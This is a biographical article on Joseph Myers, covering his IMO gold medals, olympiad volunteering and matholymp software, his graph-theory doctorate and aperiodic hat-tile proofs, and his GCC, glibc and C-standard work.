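# Joseph Myers: olympiad medallist, GNU compiler developer and chair of problem selection for IMO 2024

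## Two IMO gold medals and three decades of volunteer work for olympiads

Joseph Samuel Myers is a British mathematician and programmer. He won two gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the yearly contest for school students, and has volunteered for mathematical olympiads ever since. After a doctorate in combinatorics at Cambridge, he went into computing, where he helps maintain the GCC compiler and the glibc library, free software that most Linux systems depend on. In 2023 he and three co-authors proved that there is a single shape that can tile the plane, but only in patterns that never repeat. In 2024 he chaired the committee that shortlisted the IMO's problems.

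A 2024 article in Scientific American mistakenly gave his middle initial as K. The official results of the 1994 International Mathematical Olympiad list Joseph Samuel Myers, and Myers uses the same name in the copyright line of *Thanks*, a documentation page for his olympiad software. *UK IMO Register*, his database of past British teams, lists the 1995 contestant's education at Trinity College, Cambridge, his 2003 doctorate and his jobs at four technology companies. These records show that the medallist and the compiler developer are the same person.

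Myers, in *My mathematics*, gives many of the dates in this outline.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1992 | Begins olympiad training by correspondence with Tony Gardiner of the University of Birmingham |
| 1994, 1995 | Wins gold at the IMO in Hong Kong and in Canada |
| 1995–2003 | Studies and does research at Trinity College, Cambridge; receives his doctorate in February 2003 |
| 1996 | Begins updating the UK IMO Register |
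| 2003 | Takes on the British Mathematical Olympiad website |
| After Cambridge | Works at CodeSourcery, Mentor Graphics, Siemens and Red Hat |
| 2007, 2010 | Attends the IMO in Vietnam and in Kazakhstan as observer with the UK leader |
| 2010, 2013 | Joins the British Mathematical Olympiad's Committee, then its Subtrust |
| 2014 | Publishes the first release of matholymp, his software for running olympiads |
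| 2023 | Publishes the tiling proof with three co-authors |
| 2024 | Chairs the Problem Selection Committee of the IMO in Bath |

### How the IMO works

Romania hosted the first IMO in 1959, with seven countries. According to the International Mathematical Olympiad's *What is IMO?*, more than 110 now take part, each with a team of up to six. Contestants have four and a half hours to solve three problems on each of two consecutive days. They must write complete proofs, without calculators. Each problem is worth 7 marks, so a perfect score is 42. About half the contestants win medals, with gold, silver and bronze in a ratio of roughly 1:2:3, and anyone who misses a medal but solves one problem completely gets an honourable mention.

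The International Mathematical Olympiad's *Regulations* set out how the problems are chosen. Every country except the host may propose up to six new problems, with solutions. A Problem Selection Committee appointed by the host reduces these to a shortlist. The Jury, made up of the team leaders and a chair, then picks the six contest problems by majority vote, with one vote for each leader. It also approves the wording, translations and marking schemes. Since the leaders know the problems before the contest, they may not communicate with their contestants until the second paper is over. The shortlist stays secret until the end of the next IMO.

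Marking at the IMO is called coordination. Leaders and their deputies assess their own team's scripts, while coordinators supplied by the host assess the same scripts independently. The two sides then meet to agree on a whole-number mark from 0 to 7. If they cannot agree, the dispute goes to the problem captain, who is in charge of marking that problem, then to the chief coordinator and finally to the Jury.

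Part marks are hard to earn. Gardiner, who led the UK team in 1994, explained the marking scale to schools in the UK IMO Register's *Report on the 35th International Mathematical Olympiad* (1994). A solution that omits some key point will probably score 5 or 6. An unfinished attempt gets 3 or 4 if the idea behind it could have worked, and an intelligent approach that does not work may get 0 or 1.

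### Hong Kong 1994 and Canada 1995

The UK could not prepare its team in a residential camp lasting a month or two, as many of the strongest countries did, because school examinations filled May and June. In January 1994 about 650 students sat the first round of the British Mathematical Olympiad, and 100 went on to the second. Twenty then spent a training weekend at Trinity College, Cambridge, where they took a practice paper of IMO length, and the selectors chose a team of six and a reserve. Between April and July the team worked through IMO problems by correspondence on top of their schoolwork, and they met for a few days in Oxford just before flying out. Myers had by then been training by correspondence with Gardiner for about two years.

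| | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 | P5 | P6 | Total | Rank | UK team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994, Hong Kong | 7 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 7 | 40 | 28 | 7th of 69, with 206 marks |
| 1995, Canada | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 7 | 37 | 23 | 10th of 73, with 180 marks |

Myers won his 1994 gold medal with 40 points, the lowest score that earned gold that year. Gardiner thought the paper was easier than it should have been, and 22 contestants had perfect scores. Myers's teammate Ben Green took silver with 35, which Gardiner reckoned would have been enough for gold in most years.

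One of the two marks Myers dropped went on Problem 5, a British proposal. It concerns functions f that take real numbers greater than −1 to real numbers greater than −1 and satisfy

f(x + f(y) + x f(y)) = y + f(x) + y f(x)

for all x and y. In addition, f(x)/x must be strictly increasing for x between −1 and 0, and again for x above 0. The task is to find every such function. Putting y = x shows that the number x + f(x) + x f(x) is always a fixed point, a number that f leaves unchanged. The second condition allows at most one fixed point below zero and at most one above. Suppose u is one of these. Then 2u + u² is also a fixed point, on the same side of zero, so it has to equal u. That gives u = 0 or u = −1, and neither is allowed. Zero is therefore the only fixed point, which means that x + f(x) + x f(x) = 0 for every x, and so f(x) = −x/(1 + x). A complete answer deals with both sides of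 zero and also checks that this function does satisfy the conditions. Myers, Gardiner wrote, had missed one minor case.

Myers's scores in the official results of the 1995 International Mathematical Olympiad are more lopsided. He scored 2 points on Problem 5, which four of his teammates solved completely. He got full marks on Problem 6, on which his five teammates scored 10 points between them. He had the same total as Edward Crane, the team's other gold medallist.

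### The register, the committees and two IMOs as observer

Myers has kept the UK IMO Register since 1996, starting within a year of his last IMO. Gardiner created it, partly from a shorter list that Margaret Hayman, a former organiser of the British contest, distributed in 1979. The online version lists British teams, reserves, leaders and deputies since the country's first IMO in 1967, and also covers the Balkan, Romanian, Chinese girls' and European girls' contests. Myers publishes career details only for people who have died or have expressly agreed, and he does not distribute the fuller master copy. He does not believe the register is officially tied to the bodies that run the British olympiad.

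He has also built the UK IMO Register's archive of team reports, *Olympiad reports*. He scanned the early ones, which had appeared in magazines such as *Science Teacher* and *Mathematical Spectrum*, and converted those from 1996 onwards into web pages. In March 2026 he was still missing the IMO reports for 1981 and 1983.

The British Mathematical Olympiad Subtrust (BMOS) runs the UK's olympiad papers, training and team selection, and its members also sit on a larger Committee. Myers has maintained the website for both since February 2003. He joined the Committee in September 2010 and the Subtrust in October 2013. The British Mathematical Olympiad's *Current Committee Members* lists him as one of nine members, and its *People* page lists him as in charge of the website for 2026–2027.

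The register does not include observers, so evidence of Myers's own later trips to the IMO comes from other sources. The British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO team selected* (2007) lists him as "Observer with Leader" for the contest in Vietnam. Such an observer stays with the leader and sees the shortlist, but may speak in the Jury only if the chair asks.

*IMO 2007 in Vietnam* (Smith, 2007), by the UK leader Geoff Smith of the University of Bath, describes what Myers did there. Problem 3 that year concerned a competition in which some of the competitors are friends. A clique is a group whose members are all friends with one another, and the largest clique has an even number of members. Contestants had to prove that the competitors can be split between two rooms so that the largest cliques in the two rooms are the same size. The only known solution began with some very particular steps, for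 which the marking scheme gave part marks. Jack Shotton of the UK had written a proof that began differently and failed in its last line, so he faced a score of zero.

Myers thought this unfair, since there might be correct solutions with other openings. Several hours later he came back with a new proof that worked with various initial moves, and he circulated it on the evening before coordination. Shotton got 2 marks, though Smith does not say whether this was because of the new proof. He would have won gold without them, since his total was 31 and the cutoff was 29.

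Smith (2010) reports in *International Mathematical Olympiad 2010* that three years later, in Kazakhstan, Myers found that C7, the hardest combinatorics proposal on the shortlist, had already appeared in a paper from the American Mathematical Society. Using a published problem would be unfair to contestants who had not read it. Smith got permission for Myers, his observer, to address the Jury, but worried about his delivery: "Joseph normally speaks at the same rate that he thinks." Myers slowed down and made his case, and C7, which Smith called a very attractive problem, was removed. Smith warns that he writes his diaries partly to entertain, but the reference and the removal of C7 are matters of fact.

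### Marking at the European Girls' Mathematical Olympiad

The European Girls' Mathematical Olympiad (EGMO) began in Cambridge in April 2012, with two days of papers like the IMO. Myers maintains its website and a separate one for the 2012 event, and he has also marked at the competition. In *Observations on EGMO 2015*, Myers (2016) gives his "usual roles" as "IT and Coordinator". For the 2015 event, he travelled to Minsk with the UK team but was not part of its delegation. He was problem captain for Problem 5, responsible for presenting its marking scheme to the Jury.

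His diary of that week describes coordinating the British scripts, which came to his table. To guard against being too generous, Myers asked his partner to read them without first telling him his own view. The difficult one was by Rosie Cates, who had divided by 2 while working modulo an even number. This is an error because if 2a and 2b leave the same remainder on division by 10, for instance, a and b need only leave the same remainder on division by 5. But when Myers corrected the step and carried the correction through the rest of the proof, everything came out as Cates had written it and no extra cases arose. He thought the script deserved 6. His partner proposed 7, and Myers had to convince him that there was a mistake. The UK leaders then asked for only 3. After the coordinators explained how they were treating such slips, the leaders left to check that no cases were missing and came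 back willing to accept 6.

In *Observations on EGMO 2016*, Myers (2016) describes having the same two roles in Bușteni, Romania. This time he marked Problem 6, and his table finished before lunch because so few contestants had scored anything on it. He also wrote observations on the next three EGMOs, up to Kyiv in 2019.

### What matholymp does

For the IT half of the job, Myers wrote the matholymp software for EGMO 2012, then extended it to serve EGMO in general and later any olympiad. *Matholymp* lists nine releases between September 2014 and July 2020, all under a free licence, and *Software I maintain or maintained* still listed it among his active projects in December 2025. It has three parts, for registration, printed documents and the permanent website, and organisers can use any of them alone (*Introduction, prerequisites and downloads*).

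The work starts months before the contest, with the steps in Matholymp's *Online registration*. Organisers enter the participating countries, one at a time or from a spreadsheet file. For each country with a contact address, the program creates an account and emails the login details. The country then registers its own team, including the languages in which each contestant wants the papers. A status page shows the organisers what is missing or doubtful, but a person has to make some checks. For example, if every contestant from a country where English is not the usual language has asked for English papers only, someone should write to ask whether that is right. The organisers close registration before the event, and late changes have to go through them. The program will not accept any scores until registration is closed.

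The program uses the same data to produce invitation letters, name badges and desk labels, as Matholymp's *Document generation* describes. The exam papers need the most care. At EGMO 2015, 24 language versions of both days' papers had to be approved in one evening. Leaders receive the English text as a file with the right margins and send back their translations, and the program can list which languages still have no paper. It then produces a set of papers for each contestant in the languages they requested, with their code on every paper. If a leader writes a translation by hand, the organisers can scan it and process it the same way.

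After the exams the program prints forms for the coordinators. Staff type in the scores as they are agreed at each table, and the scores appear at once on a public scoreboard. A plainer version rotates through the countries on a screen at the venue. If the internet connection is too poor, staff can record everything in a spreadsheet and upload it later. Once the Jury has approved the medal boundaries, the organisers enter them and print the certificates.

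Matholymp's *Static site generation* covers the last stage, in which one command copies the papers to the permanent website and another adds the final scores and the participants' public details and photographs. People keep the same number every year, so the site can connect a contestant's results across contests or with later service as a leader. Links to the old registration pages can redirect to the new ones. The organisers can then shut down the registration server and, after a safe interval, delete its database, which also holds unpublished personal details.

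## Cambridge graph theory and the proof of a tile that never repeats

Andrew Thomason, a Cambridge combinatorialist, supervised Myers's doctorate at Trinity College from 1999 to 2002. Myers submitted his dissertation, which is mostly about graph minors, on 31 October 2002.

A graph here is a set of points, called vertices, with lines called edges joining some pairs of them. A minor of a graph is any graph made from it by deleting vertices or edges, or by contracting edges, which means shrinking an edge until its two ends merge into one vertex. For example, a ring of four vertices is a minor of a ring of five because contracting one edge of the larger ring produces it, though deletion alone never would.

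Extremal graph theory studies how much of something a graph can have before a particular structure must appear in it. In *Extremal Theory of Graph Minors and Directed Graphs*, Myers (2002) asked how many edges a graph can have without having a K_{2,t} minor. K_{2,t} consists of two vertices, t other vertices, and an edge from each of the two to each of the t, so K_{2,2} is a ring of four vertices. He proved that if t is greater than 10²⁹, every graph with n vertices and more than (t + 1)(n − 1)/2 edges has a K_{2,t} minor.

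This bound cannot be lowered when n − 1 is a multiple of t. A graph that reaches it has several groups of t + 1 vertices, with an edge between every two vertices in a group and one vertex shared by all the groups. For t = 3 and two groups, this gives 7 vertices and 12 edges, which is exactly (3 + 1)(7 − 1)/2. A K_{2,3} minor would need five separate pieces of this graph, one for each vertex of the minor. At most one piece can contain the shared vertex. The other pieces, at least four of them, would still be linked to one another without it, so they would all have to lie in the same group, which has only three vertices left.

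The figure of 10²⁹ is a by-product of the method. Myers used one argument for graphs with only slightly more than t vertices and another for larger graphs, and together they cover all sizes only when t is at least about 10²⁹. He conjectured that the bound also holds for smaller t, and *The edge-density for K_{2,t} minors* later proved it for every t ≥ 2.

Myers published his result in 2003 as "The extremal function for unbalanced bipartite minors". He had also conjectured that for each s there is a constant C such that an average degree (the average number of edges meeting at a vertex) of Ct always forces a K_{s,t} minor, where K_{s,t} has s vertices in place of the two in K_{2,t}. By October 2003, Kühn and Osthus (2003) had proved a stronger result in *Forcing unbalanced complete bipartite minors*. They showed that once t is large enough, any average degree a fixed percentage above t is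 sufficient, however small the percentage.

Myers's supervisor, Thomason, had worked out what average degree forces a graph to contain a complete minor, one in which every two vertices have an edge between them. He had also outlined a proof that graphs just short of this limit must resemble random graphs. In another chapter, Myers repaired a flaw he had found in that outline.

### Sorting shapes by how they tile

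In the summer of 1996 Myers started writing programs to find out which shapes tile the plane, meaning that copies of the shape cover it without gaps or overlaps. He studied polyominoes, which are squares joined edge to edge, and the similar shapes made from hexagons or equilateral triangles. He ran the programs first on single computers and then, in 2003, on a group of machines in the Cambridge mathematics department. Paul Church extended the search in 2007 on SHARCNET, a Canadian computing network.

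The results for polykites came later, in 2023 and 2024. Lines from the centre of each hexagon in a honeycomb to the midpoints of its sides divide the hexagon into six kites. A polykite is a shape made by joining some of these kites, and an 8-kite has eight.

Myers puts each shape in the first class that fits, beginning with the simplest kind of tiling. The counts for 8-kites are:

| Class | What it means | Number of 8-kites |
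|---|---|---|
| Has a hole | No copy can fill the hole, so the shape cannot tile | 28 |
| Translation | The copies can all face the same way | 0 |
| Half-turn | Some copies need turning through 180° | 0 |
| Isohedral | Some tiling has the same view from every tile, out to infinity | 37 |
| Anisohedral | The shape tiles, but never isohedrally | 3 |
| Non-tiler | The shape does not tile at all | 805 |
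| Total | | 873 |

Tilings in the translation and half-turn classes are isohedral too, but Myers counts them separately because a simple condition on the shape's outline is enough to detect them. For anisohedral shapes he also finds the isohedral number, the smallest number of different kinds of position the tiles can occupy in a tiling. Two of the three anisohedral 8-kites have isohedral number 3, and the third, the hat, has an infinite isohedral number.

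The hat is an aperiodic monotile, a single shape that tiles the plane but never in a pattern that repeats by translation. Myers's programs could not have identified it as one. They surround a shape with copies of itself in every possible way, then try to surround the results, and so on. If at some stage nothing more fits, the shape does not tile. If they find a patch that can repeat to fill the plane, the shape tiles periodically. Neither happens with an aperiodic monotile, so the programs would run forever without their built-in limit on size. When they reach that limit they exit with an error, which could also mean that the shape has a very complicated periodic tiling.

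The programs have produced many results on shapes that do tile periodically. Craig Kaplan, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo in Canada, calls Myers the main source of data on isohedral numbers. Kaplan's *The Path to Aperiodic Monotiles* (2025) reports that Myers found examples of every isohedral number up to ten except seven. The shape with the highest known isohedral number is made of 16 hexagons. Myers found no sign of an aperiodic shape among trillions of polyominoes and shapes made from hexagons or triangles.

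### The discovery of the hat

Mathematicians had known since the 1960s that a set of several shapes can force a pattern that never repeats. Robert Berger's first set had more than 20,000 tiles, and in the 1970s Roger Penrose reduced the number to two. Nobody knew whether one shape was enough.

David Smith, a retired print technician in Yorkshire, found the hat in mid-November 2022 while playing with shapes in a puzzle program, according to Quanta Magazine's *Hobbyist Finds Math's Elusive 'Einstein' Tile* (2023). He could build large patches of it but could not find a pattern that repeated, so he emailed Kaplan. In 2023 they brought in Myers and Chaim Goodman-Strauss, a mathematician at the National Museum of Mathematics in New York. All four were on the same mailing list about tilings.

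*An Aperiodic Monotile* (Smith, Myers and colleagues, 2024) describes two tests with existing software that had already shown how unusual the hat was. Kaplan's program counted how many complete rings of hats could fit around a central one. It found at least 16, while the record for a shape that does not tile was six. A modified version of Myers's program showed that if the hat tiled periodically, its isohedral number would be at least 64, while the record was ten. If the hat was not aperiodic, it would therefore break one of these records by a wide margin. A Trinity studentship for 2002–3 had partly funded the development of Myers's software.

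Kaplan had found rules for building patches of any size before Myers joined. In his blog post *Aperiodic Monotiles*, Kaplan calls Myers "the mathematical MVP" of the team and credits him with completing the first rigorous proof that the hat is aperiodic. Myers then worked out that the turtle, a ten-kite shape Smith had found in December, is also aperiodic. This led to the discovery that both belong to a continuous family of shapes that tile in the same way, and Myers used this discovery in a second, quite different proof. The New York Times report, which Portside reprinted, also credits Myers with both proofs and the new technique in the second.

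### The first proof: clusters within clusters

The first proof depends on grouping the hats into four kinds of cluster. Every tiling contains some hats that are mirror images of the rest, and each of these forms a cluster called H with the shell of three ordinary hats next to it. The remaining hats form the other three kinds. T is a single hat, while P and F are both pairs but have different surroundings. Simplifying the outlines of the four clusters gives four "metatiles": a hexagon, a triangle, a parallelogram and a pentagon. The bumps and dents of the original outlines become rules about which edges can go together.

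The metatiles then combine into four larger supertiles. These fit together by rules equivalent to those for the metatiles, though they are not exact enlargements of them. The same step can therefore be repeated on the supertiles and on each larger set of tiles, producing arbitrarily large patches of hats. By a standard theorem, the hat must then tile the whole plane.

The last step is to rule out a repeating pattern. The proof shows that every tiling by hats has this hierarchy of supertiles, and that each hat belongs to just one supertile at each level. If shifting the whole tiling by some distance left it unchanged, a supertile at a high enough level would be large enough to overlap its own shifted copy. A hat in the overlap would then belong to two supertiles at the same level, which is impossible.

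The team needed a computer to show that every tiling breaks up into the four clusters. They listed all 188 patches that consist of a hat and two rings of neighbours and can take at least one more ring. A set of rules labels each hat according to its immediate neighbours, and the computer checked that the labels fitted the clusters in every patch. At most 63 of the patches can occur in a real tiling, but it was simpler to check all 188. Two members of the team wrote separate programs and compared the results.

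### The second proof: lengths that cannot match

Myers's second proof that no tiling by hats repeats needs no computer. The hat's edges have lengths 1 and √3, counting its one side of length 2 as two edges. Either length can change while the angles stay the same, and the tiling adjusts to fit. If the edges of length 1 shrink to zero, the hat becomes a "chevron" of four equilateral triangles with side √3 and total area 3√3. If the edges of length √3 shrink to zero instead, it becomes a "comet" of eight equilateral triangles with side 1 and total area 2√3.

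If there were a periodic tiling by hats, shrinking the edges would turn it into a periodic tiling by chevrons and another by comets. Every shift that leaves the chevron tiling unchanged would have a counterpart in the comet tiling, and going from one to the other would multiply areas by 2/3.

The proof next shows that this change of scale must be the same in every direction. The kites in the underlying grid face six ways, and a tiling must use all six equally often. A single hat contains two kites facing each of two directions and one facing each of the other four, so hats in three groups of orientations must appear in equal numbers to balance the directions. Smith and colleagues use this balance to find three shifts of equal length in the chevron tiling, at 120° to one another, whose counterparts in the comet tiling are also equal in length and at 120°. All distances must therefore scale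 by the same factor, which must be √(2/3) because areas scale by 2/3.

But no shift can change length by that factor. On a grid of equilateral triangles with sides 1, the square of the distance between two grid points has the form m² + mn + n², where m and n are whole numbers. This is odd unless m and n are both even, in which case halving them both divides it by 4. Any positive number of this form therefore has an even number of factors of 2. The squared length of a shift in the chevron tiling is 3N, where N is of this form, because the chevron's triangles have sides √3. The squared length of its counterpart would be two-thirds of that, or 2N, and would also have to be of this form. N and 2N cannot both have an even number of factors of 2, so the periodic tiling cannot exist.

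This argument still relies on the supertiles to show that the hat tiles the plane, but it does not need the computer check that every tiling is built from them.

Ignoring differences in size, the same family contains infinitely many aperiodic shapes and only three exceptions: the chevron, the comet, and Tile(1,1), whose edges are all the same length. Myers's tables now cover every polykite with up to 25 kites, more than two trillion shapes, and the only aperiodic ones are the hat and the turtle.

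### A tile that needs no mirror images

After the team put the hat paper online in March 2023, a common objection was that the hat should count as two shapes, because about one hat in seven has to be a mirror image of the others. Unlike a paper hat, a glazed ceramic one cannot be turned over to make its mirror image. Kaplan disagreed with the objection because geometers normally treat a shape and its mirror image as congruent. Still, the team did not know whether a single shape could be aperiodic without mirror images.

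Smith found the answer in Tile(1,1), one of the three exceptions. It can tile periodically if mirror images are allowed, but he noticed that its tilings were strange again when he left them out. *A Chiral Aperiodic Monotile* (Smith, Myers and colleagues, 2024) proves that every tiling by Tile(1,1) without mirror images is non-periodic.

A small change to the edges removes the need to forbid mirror images. Each straight edge becomes an S-shaped curve that looks the same after a half-turn. Two copies of the new tile can still fit together along an edge, but a copy and a mirror image cannot, because the mirror image's S is reversed. The team called the resulting shapes Spectres. A Spectre tiles the plane, but only without mirror images and never periodically.

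The proof again groups tiles into larger and larger clusters and uses a computer to check the cases. Spectres do not lie on a grid of kites, so checking them directly would have been harder. But each Spectre tiling corresponds to a tiling by a mixture of hats and turtles, so the team could adapt the programs they already had. Each step up in the hierarchy reverses the handedness of the tiles, which the team had never seen before in a tiling of this kind.

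### Plans for a computer-checked proof

The programs behind the hat proof check a long list of cases, but they do not check the reasoning around them. Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can verify, could be used to check both. In March 2023, Roberts suggested the hat paper as a possible project in *An Aperiodic Monotile*, a discussion thread for Lean users (Roberts, 2023). Myers replied that he hoped to work on it, probably from late 2024 or later.

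Myers expected the geometry to take much more work than the combinatorics. Some steps that are obvious to a person would probably depend on the Jordan curve theorem, which states that a closed loop divides the plane into an inside and an outside. Lean's shared library, mathlib, would need a suitable version of the theorem first, and he did not think he was the right person to write it. Even showing that the hat's outline does not cross itself means comparing 78 pairs of sides. He also noted that a full formal version would have to classify all the hat's tilings. Since that classification would itself prove aperiodicity, formalizing his second proof might add no new result.

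Myers has since set up a Lean repository for the two papers. Reservoir, an index of Lean packages, describes it as a staging area for material not yet in mathlib. In January 2026 he offered to start moving its definitions and basic results into mathlib, before anything more substantial was built on them.

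## Work on GCC, glibc and the C language standard

A compiler translates the code people write into the machine code a processor runs. GCC compiles C, C++, Fortran and several other languages. Each language has its own front end, which reads the source code, checks it against the rules of the language and converts it to an internal form. The rest of GCC optimises that form and produces machine code for a particular kind of processor.

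A C library supplies the functions that the C standard specifies, such as those for printing text, allocating memory and calculating square roots. On most Linux systems that library is glibc, and programs in other languages usually depend on it too. If a new version of GCC or glibc rejects something that the old one accepted, the people who maintain other software may have to change their code.

### Roles and employers

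Myers was still doing his doctorate when he took on his first duties at GCC. Pfeifer (2001) announced Myers's appointment in *Joseph S. Myers, documentation co-maintainer* that December, adding that it would surprise nobody who read the project's patches. GCC's list of contributors also credits him with work on C99 (the 1999 version of the C standard), support for the PDP-11 (a minicomputer from the 1970s), and format checking, which catches mismatches between a template for printed text and the values meant to fill it.

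In *GCC, glibc, GNU toolchain and C standards development*, Myers (2023) describes himself as a co-maintainer of the C front end, a global reviewer and a release manager. The maintainer of one part of GCC can approve changes to that part, while global reviewers can approve changes to any part, according to the project's list of maintainers as Taylor (2009) updated it. Myers became a global reviewer between January 2009 and December 2023.

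New versions of GCC appear about once a year. Developers make large changes during an early period called stage 1, then concentrate on fixing bugs. The release managers decide when each stage ends and when a version is ready. Mark Mitchell was the only release manager until 8 January 2008, when Myers, Jakub Jelinek and Richard Guenther joined him.

In December 2013 the GCC Steering Committee (2013) welcomed Myers as its newest member. According to GCC's page on the committee, it dates from 1998 and exists to stop any one person or organisation from getting control of the project. Members serve as individuals, not as representatives of their employers. The committee reviews nominations for maintainers and decides whether to accept major additions, such as a front end for another language, but it acts only when someone raises an issue. A new member must be approved by every existing member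 and by the head of the GNU Project or an assistant, according to GCC's description of its procedures.

Myers also maintains and develops glibc, and he used to maintain EGLIBC, a variant for embedded systems. In December 2025 he still listed GCC, glibc and C standards development as active work.

The email addresses on his messages roughly follow his jobs. He had a Cambridge address in 2001 and by March 2005 was writing from CodeSourcery, a company that developed GCC for paying customers. Mentor Graphics bought CodeSourcery in 2010 and Siemens bought Mentor in 2017, but Myers kept the CodeSourcery address in GCC's list of maintainers until 30 December 2023. That day Myers (2023), in *[committed] MAINTAINERS*, replaced it with a personal one and said he would update it again in January. On 8 January Myers (2024), in a second *[committed] MAINTAINERS* message, changed it to an address at the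 Linux company Red Hat. The British Mathematical Olympiad's *People 2024–2025* and its current committee list both give Red Hat as his affiliation.

### Why (int)(1.0 + 2.0) is not a constant

Some places in a C program need a whole number that is fixed before the program runs. One example is an enumeration, a list of names that each stand for a number. C99 requires the programmer to write such a number as an integer constant expression, which must have an integer type and can contain only certain operands, such as whole numbers and single characters. A floating-point constant like 3.0 can appear only as the immediate operand of a cast, which converts a value to another type.

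The expression (int)3.0 meets this rule because the cast applies directly to 3.0. The expression (int)(1.0 + 2.0) is not an integer constant expression, even though its value is always 3, because the two floating-point constants are operands of the plus sign and the cast applies to their sum.

The difference also matters for arrays. C99 introduced the variable length array, or VLA, whose length the program can compute at run time. An array is a VLA whenever its length is not an integer constant expression, even if that length can never vary. Inside a function, `int a[(int)3.0]` is an ordinary array and `int a[(int)(1.0 + 2.0)]` is a VLA. A programmer can make the ordinary array static, so that it keeps its contents between calls, but C does not allow a static VLA.

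Before version 4.5, GCC did not apply these rules properly. It simplified, or "folded", expressions while reading them, then checked whether the result was a plain number. Folding turns 1.0 + 2.0 into 3.0 and (int)3.0 into 3, which the compiler could not distinguish from a 3 that the programmer had typed.

As a result, GCC 4.1 accepted n - n + n - n as a constant array index but rejected n + n - n - n, although both are always zero when n is an unsigned integer variable. Working from the left, GCC could cancel n - n and then the next pair, but it could not simplify n + n to a constant. A change to the folding code could change which programs GCC accepted. Myers wanted definite rules that did not depend on "what that day's compiler happens to fold".

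### A model built from yes-or-no attributes

Myers's *Model of constant expressions in C99* gives every expression 12 true-or-false attributes and shows how to calculate them from the attributes of its parts. Two of these attributes explain the example. One records whether the expression is a floating-point constant on its own, and the other records whether all its operands are of kinds that an integer constant expression can contain.

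For 3.0, the first attribute is true and the second is false. For an addition, the first is always false, and the second is true only if it is true for both operands. For a cast to an integer type, the second is true if the expression directly inside the cast is a floating-point constant. An integer constant expression must have an integer type and allowed operands, with no overflow and no forbidden operators, such as function calls.

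| Expression | Floating-point constant on its own? | Allowed operands? | Integer constant expression? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | Yes | No | No |
| (int)3.0 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 1.0 + 2.0 | No | No | No |
| (int)(1.0 + 2.0) | No | No | No |

None of these answers depends on whether the compiler has already reduced the sum to 3. The last expression is still what C99 calls an arithmetic constant expression, so it can initialize a static variable.

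The model also covers code that never runs. The expression 1 ? 0 : 1/0 means "if 1 is true, take 0, otherwise take 1/0". It is an integer constant expression because the division by zero never happens, but 0 * (1/0) is not one because the program would have to do the division first. A variable is not an allowed operand even in the part that never runs, so 1 ? 1 : i does not qualify.

Myers had to choose between interpretations where the standard was unclear. His *Problems with constant expressions in C99* lists nine difficulties. For instance, the standard does not say whether a parenthesised constant still counts as the immediate operand of a cast. He assumed that it does, so that (int)(3.0) is as acceptable as (int)3.0. He also asked whether a compiler may recognise extra kinds of integer constant expression. C99 lets compilers accept "other forms" of constant expression, and an earlier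 ruling by the standards committee suggested that these could include integer ones. Some people in an online discussion group about the standard disagreed.

He was reluctant to have GCC extend the language by itself. In *C constant expressions proposals* (August 2004), Dos Reis argued that C should allow certain const variables, which the program may not change, in constant expressions. Myers replied that GCC should wait for the standards committee to take the lead. The committee eventually added named constants of this kind in C23, the standard published in 2024, but with a new keyword, constexpr.

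### The UK C panel and Defect Report 312

That committee is WG14, the international group responsible for the C standard, ISO/IEC 9899. National standards bodies take part in its work, and the British body, the BSI, has a panel on C. Myers belonged to the panel from June 2001 until it closed in September 2008. The BSI set it up again in 2013, and he is its convenor. He was in the UK delegation at WG14's London meeting in April 2007 and led the delegation at the London meeting in March 2011.

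Much of this work is finding places where the standard is unclear, contradictory or wrong. Myers has submitted 18 defect reports to WG14, numbered 311–317, 339–343 and 440–445. Clive Feather and Fred Tydeman wrote another eight about problems Myers found.

In *Defect Report #312*, Myers (2005) asked about the phrase "known constant size". His example used (int)+1.0, which is not an integer constant expression because 1.0 is the operand of the plus sign instead of the cast. The array type int[(int)+1.0] is therefore a variable-length array (VLA) type, although its length is always 1.

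Myers then considered int[1][(int)+1.0], an array whose only element is itself such an array. C99 said that an array is not a VLA if its length is an integer constant expression and its elements have a known constant size. The outer length, 1, is an integer constant expression. The element is a VLA, but its size is obvious. If that counts as a known constant size, the outer array is not a VLA, and a programmer could declare it static but could not declare a static array of the element's type.

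WG14 ruled out that reading by adding a definition under which a VLA never has known constant size, so the outer array in the example is a VLA too. *Issue 0312*, the report's entry in WG14's issue list, marks the problem as fixed in the third set of corrections to C99.

The committee also objected to an assumption in the question. Myers had written "suppose" that a compiler accepts no extra forms of constant expression, which implied that a compiler could otherwise treat (int)+1.0 as an integer constant expression. WG14 answered that a compiler may accept other forms of constant expression, but they do not become integer constant expressions, and the compiler must still report an error or warning where the standard requires one. This settled the question about extra forms that Myers had raised in his list.

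Not every report led to new wording. In the next one, Myers suggested that arrays of variable length arrays (VLAs) with no stated outer length should count as VLAs. WG14 replied in *Issue 0313* that the existing text already made it an error to initialise such arrays.

The distinction in Defect Report 312 came up again in February 2016, when Brady (2016), in *[RFC] [PATCH] Add __array_size keyword*, proposed an operator to give the number of elements in an array. Myers asked what it should do with int b[2][a], where a is a variable. The elements of b are variable-length arrays, which makes b one too, but b always has two elements, so the operator could reasonably give a constant. WG14 has since adopted such an operator, _Countof, for the next version of C.

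### Putting the rules into GCC 4.5

On 24 October 2008, Myers posted a patch, *[4.5] C constant expressions, VLAs etc. fixes*, that fixed six reported bugs. It followed WG14's answer by interpreting integer constant expressions strictly, but still accepted many non-standard expressions as initial values for variables. Myers asked other developers to approve the parts outside the C front end and kept the patch on a separate branch until stage 1 of GCC 4.5.

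His formal models used sixteen attributes for each expression, but the compiler does not store them all. Instead it delays most folding as long as possible, then searches the expression for forbidden operands. It still folds integer constant expressions immediately, so (int)3.0 becomes a plain 3. When it folds a cast like (int)(1.0 + 2.0), it puts the resulting 3 in a wrapper that marks it, for later checks, as not an integer constant expression. A new internal marker handles expressions such as 1/0, which can appear inside an integer constant expression only where the program never evaluates them.

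The patch broke a part of glibc's tgmath.h that Myers had written himself. This file lets programmers write sqrt for several types of number and have the compiler pick the right function. His code relied on an expression that he had intended to be an integer constant expression, but it was not one for floating-point types. He added a fix for the file to the GCC tool that corrects faulty system files when someone installs the compiler, and said he would send the fix to glibc as well.

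Developers of Clang, another C compiler, noticed the patch within hours. Friedman (2008) commented in *Interesting constant expr work in gcc land* that GCC was "finally going to fix that". He thought the main difference was that GCC folds expressions, whereas Clang evaluates them when it needs the value.

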